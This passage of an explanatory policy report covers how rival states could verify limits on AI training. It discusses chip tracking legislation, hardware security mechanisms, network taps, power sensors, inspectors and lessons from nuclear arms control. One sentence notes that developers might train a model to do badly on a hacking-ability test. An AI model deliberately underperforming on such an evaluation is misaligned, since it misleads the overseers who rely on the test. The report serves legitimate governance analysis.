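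The US Congress is considering whether to require checks of this sort on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require exporters to fit advanced chips with some means of detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the vote came a week after a co-founder of Super Micro, an American computer maker, was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Banks's website, said that the Senate would add the measure to its annual defence bill. The measure was still under consideration in mid-November, with the final text of the defence bill due in December.

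The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

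The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that a compulsory location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that timed messages protect privacy and that better tracking would let the United States approve more exports.

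The bill may produce less tracking than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, so it need not use timed messages. It could choose "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice, so smugglers could move chips back before an expected visit. The original bill set a 180-day deadline, according to the website Legis1, while the committee's version allows a year.

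Even a strict version would cover only exported American chips. China could not use it to learn how many chips the United States had at home, nor could the United States use it to learn how many China had made for itself. Its main value for a treaty would be as a large trial of the technology.

### Six layers of verification

A complete register would show where the chips are but not what they are doing. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, divide verification into four tasks. The Verifier has to confirm that the Prover described its declared work truthfully, that this work followed the rules, that declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large stock of chips hidden elsewhere. Their analysis covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months. The system is only about as good as its weakest part, because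 a rational cheater would target whichever task the Verifier does worst.

They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks if the others failed. Three of the layers use hardware-enabled mechanisms or similar devices, which are built into or attached to AI chips and report or limit how the chips are used.

The chips' own security features would give the clearest view. Secure boot, which is already common, lets a chip run only approved control software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, showing which code and data produced which model. It could also disable the chip unless its licence is regularly renewed, so hidden chips would soon become useless.

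However, the Prover has the chips and may have designed them. Baker and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its security technologies and AMD's. Software updates usually can't fix hardware flaws, and replacing even 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Parts of this layer already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties combine secret data inside a chip and see only the agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation. The pilot provided useful experience, but working with willing partners is much easier than securing a chip against a government trying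 to break it.

Network taps sit outside the chips and record a random sample of the data passing between them. A trusted computer then checks whether the sample fits the declared job. Engineers can design taps purely for security and attach some versions to existing chips. The most informative taps would have to sit on the fastest links, but manufacturers sometimes build these into the same package as the chip, and tapping them there would require new hardware. The Prover would also have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic.

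A related design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a secure processor beside the AI chip, and a protective enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone opened it. In 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Funding has been small for such demanding work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, with a further $2–10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general after a 2025 announcement.

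A cruder device might be ready sooner. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send out text answers but too slow to share the updates that a large training run needs. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this would take only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors to make sure nobody added another cable. It would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

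Analog sensors, such as power meters, would help the Verifier estimate how much work the chips had done. As in Shavit's design, trusted chips would rerun samples of the declared work. If the data centre had used more power than the declared work needed, or taken suspiciously long, its chips might also have been doing something else. The sensors can be simple, perhaps one per server rack. The analysis is harder because nobody has a complete method for turning power readings into a reliable count of operations, and the power used by a small secret job could fall within the margin of error. Classifiers that only distinguish training from other work, like the one that reached 97% accuracy, are too coarse to complete any of the four tasks alone.

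Taps and sensors can't detect a data centre the Verifier doesn't know about, because nobody will have installed them there. For hidden chips, Baker and colleagues rely instead on tracking chips from the factory or on chips and servers that lock themselves. But the Verifier must first find the factories, and perhaps the older chips, to check that the locks are there. The technical layers therefore back each other up less well against hidden data centres than against false declarations.

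The other three layers depend on people, and states could introduce them much sooner. A whistleblower programme would offer employees anonymity, rewards and regular meetings with the Verifier. Many people might come forward, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, and these lists may not include those who built and maintained the data centres. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). A government could guard against whistleblowers by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

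Interviews might uncover information that staff did not intend to reveal. Inspectors would ask a narrow set of agreed questions and look for inconsistent answers, much as the IAEA can interview people in nuclear programmes under the Additional Protocol. Well-rehearsed liars might go undetected. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because they would be easy to abuse.

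National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, using spies, hacking and intercepted messages. They already do this kind of work, and it may be the best way to find undeclared sites. But nobody can predict how much they would find, and other governments may distrust their evidence, as in nuclear arms control.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they conclude that until researchers make substantial progress, a Prover could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. Many of these technologies have never been built or tested against serious attacks. An agreement made soon would have to rely heavily on human sources, whose chance of catching a violation is unknown.

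### Using inspectors instead of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that states could often do without technology that does not exist yet if they let inspectors into their data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while remote location checks probably need more secure chips. In their 2024 survey of ten verification methods, Wasil and colleagues similarly separated those that a state can use alone, such as satellite imaging, from those that need the other side's permission or special hardware.

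In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty based on giving inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Under the treaty, led by the United States and China, states would gather AI chips into monitored facilities open to inspectors. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside these facilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

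Gathering the chips together would leave fewer places to inspect and would make any large private collection illegal, whatever its owner did with it. States would still have to find the existing chips first, including any hidden stocks. For this, the draft relies on sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

The limit of 16 chips also leaves some room for cheating. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOPs, but they would pass 10^22 in about a week. An owner could therefore break the rule on approval without exceeding the chip limit. A hundred such groups working together could in theory reach 10^24 in a week, though slow connections between them would make it take longer. The limit is much better at preventing a secret run the size of Grok 4's, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand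 years.

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

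## Making verification acceptable to rival states

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would open every large data centre to inspectors. Governments often refuse inspections even when they intend to comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn its layout and the strength of its defences. If the trade-off is severe, any agreement that rivals could verify would reveal too much for them to accept.

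### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman set out the problem in a model of two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches for signs of it. An agreement without inspections can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where

- k is the cost of an attempt to arm;
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds;
- G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with the punishment for getting caught;
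- τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war;
- δ, which is less than 1, discounts whatever happens a period later.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most a cheat can lose, which is the whole saving multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. Cheating is discovered if the attempt works, because everyone can then see the new weapons, or if the other side detects it early.

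Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war. If they only raised τ, a state could always accept enough inspection to make an agreement hold, and the fear of secret cheating would not explain why arms races happen. Because inspections do both, the inspecting side must still prefer the agreement to using what it has learned, and the inspected side must still prefer it to expelling the inspectors and arming. Inspections must therefore reveal a minimum amount, but there is also a maximum they can safely reveal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

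In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States were only four on-site inspections a year apart. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. American officials believed that Moscow mainly feared giving away military secrets, such as the location of targets. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

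Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern in the years between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit would have required intrusive inspections, and Britain did not want anyone to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones. Very large AI data centres are about as easy to detect as battleships under construction, but their chips, like aircraft factories, can serve both civilian and military purposes.

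Iraq before the 2003 war is the most worrying case for AI verification. Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The inspectors had good reason to ask for access, since the same office had the job of concealing weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was protecting the regime and had no weapons programme to hide. American officials took its refusals as evidence of a programme, and that mistaken inference contributed to the war. Shavit's design for AI verification also treats a refused inspection as a sign of guilt.

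### How later treaties protected secrets

The trade-off between verification and secrecy can ease when equipment improves or states reconsider how much their secrets are worth. Both happened during the INF Treaty talks. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, they asked to inspect only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides understood that some violations would go undetected. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

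Under New START, the host opened the front end of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without studying their design. Baker lists other precautions, including escorts for inspectors, checks on their equipment and cameras that did not transmit live pictures. START I let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. In 1998 the IAEA reported that no leak of confidential safeguards information had been substantiated since 1970, and that no government had complained of one. The agency was judging itself, but governments would have had good reason to complain about any leak.

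The closest AI equivalent of the soft cover is the trusted cluster, which reruns part of a training run and reports only a pass or a fail. Anyone can see that a cover hides a warhead, but each side's engineers must be confident that the other side has not tampered with the cluster's chips or software, and a general or a senator would have to rely on their judgment.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest giving access to a third party that reveals only whether the state is complying. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes Australia as a provider of AI verification. But China might doubt the impartiality of an American ally, and Iraq's experience shows why a state would worry that spies could infiltrate even a neutral body.

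### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than problems states have already overcome. He counts a problem as manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater problem and worked well. He expects secrecy, cost, and a lack of precedents and legal powers to be problems. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover, though the views are his own. This might bias the work in either direction, since verification would burden OpenAI but could also restrain its competitors.

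Nearly every state has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept nuclear missiles. The location of a data centre is probably less sensitive. States have also let inspectors and cameras near centrifuges whose designs are secret. But AI lacks a proven way to inspect chips without exposing the data and models on them, and developing one is the first of the two main preparations Baker recommends.

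He compares the cost of AI inspections with the cost of IAEA safeguards in three ways, and calls the two "roughly similar" if the AI cost is less than ten times as large.

| Measure | IAEA safeguards | AI chips | Main assumptions for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | about 2,900 | roughly similar | 100 to 1,000 large data centres, only some of which have advanced AI chips |
| Items examined a year | about 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 | 2.5 billion usable chips; a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year; 90% chance of detection |
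| World output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% | A violation takes 10,000 chips for a year; each examination stops 100 chips for a day; AI chips produce the entire world output |

The IAEA figure for items combines 25,000 seals with about 140,000 other items, a number based on the assumption that inspectors check 250 items at each of 560 facilities. Some of the AI assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, such as a stock of chips more than a hundred times larger than the world had in late 2025. But a secret run might last a month instead of a year, which would require more frequent sampling. Shavit's formula accounts for this, and it gives 153,000 samples a year for late 2025, close to the IAEA's total.

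The labour required also looks comparable to the IAEA's. If the IAEA's 280 inspectors handle 165,000 items a year, each handles about 590, fewer than the 1,000 chips that Shavit guesses an inspector could check. At the IAEA's rate, 153,000 samples would take about 260 inspectors. These estimates are rough, and Baker warns against treating his own figures as robust predictions. But even if they are several times too low, inspectors' salaries are unlikely to prevent a treaty. Coe and Vaynman leave such costs out of their model because they are usually negligible next to the cost of an arms race.

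The hardware is a bigger worry. Baker's comparison excludes the cost of building security features into chips and any computing power lost to running them. He says only that research could, in theory, reduce both to an acceptable level. Replacing even 4 million H100s would cost about 800 times what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022.

Baker's second preparation is to start with a limited system that can grow. The strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones. IAEA safeguards first covered only research and experimental reactors, then expanded to every declared facility in a state long before the Additional Protocol. In the early years, governments would have considered short-notice inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. The IAEA's legal powers also affected how quickly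 it could strengthen safeguards. In the 1990s, its members could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but those that each state had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere.

States without nuclear weapons feared that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed states helped make safeguards fairer and more acceptable by volunteering to accept them on their own commercial plants. An American offer to open some of its data centres to inspection might similarly make AI verification more acceptable to other states.

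The gradual growth of nuclear safeguards is a less comforting precedent for speed. Safeguards took more than thirty years to get from research reactors to the Additional Protocol, and the last step followed a near disaster. AI computing capacity is more than doubling every year. Baker also acknowledges that governments negotiated nuclear verification after seeing what the bombs could do, while some AI risks are still speculative, so governments will probably accept less inconvenience to prevent them.

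### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Baker considers the obstacles one at a time, but Daley's main objection is that in AI, solving one can make another worse. More monitoring gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Protecting those secrets leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand still more monitoring. Better AI tools help inspectors detect cheating, but also help them infer things the treaty doesn't entitle them to know. For example, a classifier that uses measurements of a chip's electric current to distinguish training from other work would help catch an undeclared training run. It would also reveal to a rival when a state was training and for how long, and a better classifier might reveal more.

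This could happen, but it doesn't have to. The sensor in the INF talks gave the Americans enough assurance while exposing less than their original proposal would have. A check that released only a pass or a fail would also limit the damage, because even a cleverer analyst would have no other data to study. Confidential checking is therefore the best answer to Daley's objection, although nobody has yet shown that it can withstand a state determined to defeat it.

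His other objection is harder to answer with technology. Nuclear treaties were possible partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it, and a few extra missiles would not have changed that. But the first country to build a much more powerful AI might gain a lasting advantage. A country that expected to win such a race would have little reason to accept monitoring, even if the trailing country welcomed it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, likewise start from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful, which they say is why the United States and China are investing so heavily.

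Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that arming is gradual, so any single attempt is unlikely to succeed before the other side can react. If one secret training run had a good chance of producing a decisive lead, both λ and G would be large. Once λG exceeds S + k/δ, the agreement fails even if the other side is certain to detect every attempt that has not yet succeeded (τ = 1), because detection would come too late. Whether an AI agreement could hold therefore depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would last, which nobody knows.

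### Is the nuclear comparison a good one?

The comparison with nuclear arms control has influential supporters and is popular with researchers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw nuclear lessons for AI.

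Critics think the nuclear analogy misleads governments. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

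These criticisms weaken the larger analogy more than the lessons about verification. Panda and McKeon count verification among the areas where nuclear experience offers useful guidance. Daley thinks negotiators can learn from the history how to reason about access, secrecy and doubt, but not whether rivals will want an agreement. Starting with domestic rules would also help a later treaty, since companies would already be keeping records that an international verifier could use.

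Inspectors can also only check a rule that both sides can measure. The naval treaties between the wars limited tonnage and the calibre of guns. Governments also discussed restricting "offensive" weapons, but each tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. They would have the same argument over a ban on "dangerous" AI. Counting FLOPs is closer to counting tonnage, but it is a loose guide to what a model can do, as GPT-5 showed. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set score on a test of hacking ability. That is measurable, but the parties would have to agree on the test and make sure that developers could not train a model to do badly on it. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that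 independent auditors can check.

Narrow rules make compliance easier to measure and secrets easier to protect. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that inspections of the bases would have given the United States targets for a future attack. An AI agreement could cover only the largest runs in commercial data centres. But rivals can shift their efforts to whatever a narrow rule leaves out. The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships, while other kinds of arming continued.

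Daley considers an even more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would give each other advance notice of any training run above a set size. An undeclared run above that size would be a violation, but neither country would have to stop training or agree on which models were too dangerous. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run office would compare them with chip inventories and request access if the two did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Advance notice would reduce the risk of an unwelcome surprise, which both governments might value if neither expected a small lead to last. The agreement would still require cooperation from other countries that host the chips, and a way to find hidden ones.

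### Preparing before there is a treaty

Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for many more teams to design verification systems and test them against specific claims, so that governments have several options. It cites Project Vela, an American research programme that began in 1959 and improved the detection of nuclear tests. Vela funded much of the seismology that later allowed scientists to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The difficulty of doing so had made inspections necessary in 1963.

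Experts from the two countries could also make contact early. Panda and McKeon propose an expert exchange on verification. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans favoured burying a cable near the bomb to record the shock wave as it crushed the cable, while the Soviets preferred seismometers. In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with new rules for verification.

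An AI version could be much cheaper. Each country could train a model of no military value in one of its own data centres and let the other's engineers try out power meters, network taps and training reruns. The hosts could cheat in agreed ways to see whether the visitors noticed. Neither side would have to reveal its best models or sign a treaty first, and both would learn how much sensitive information each method reveals.
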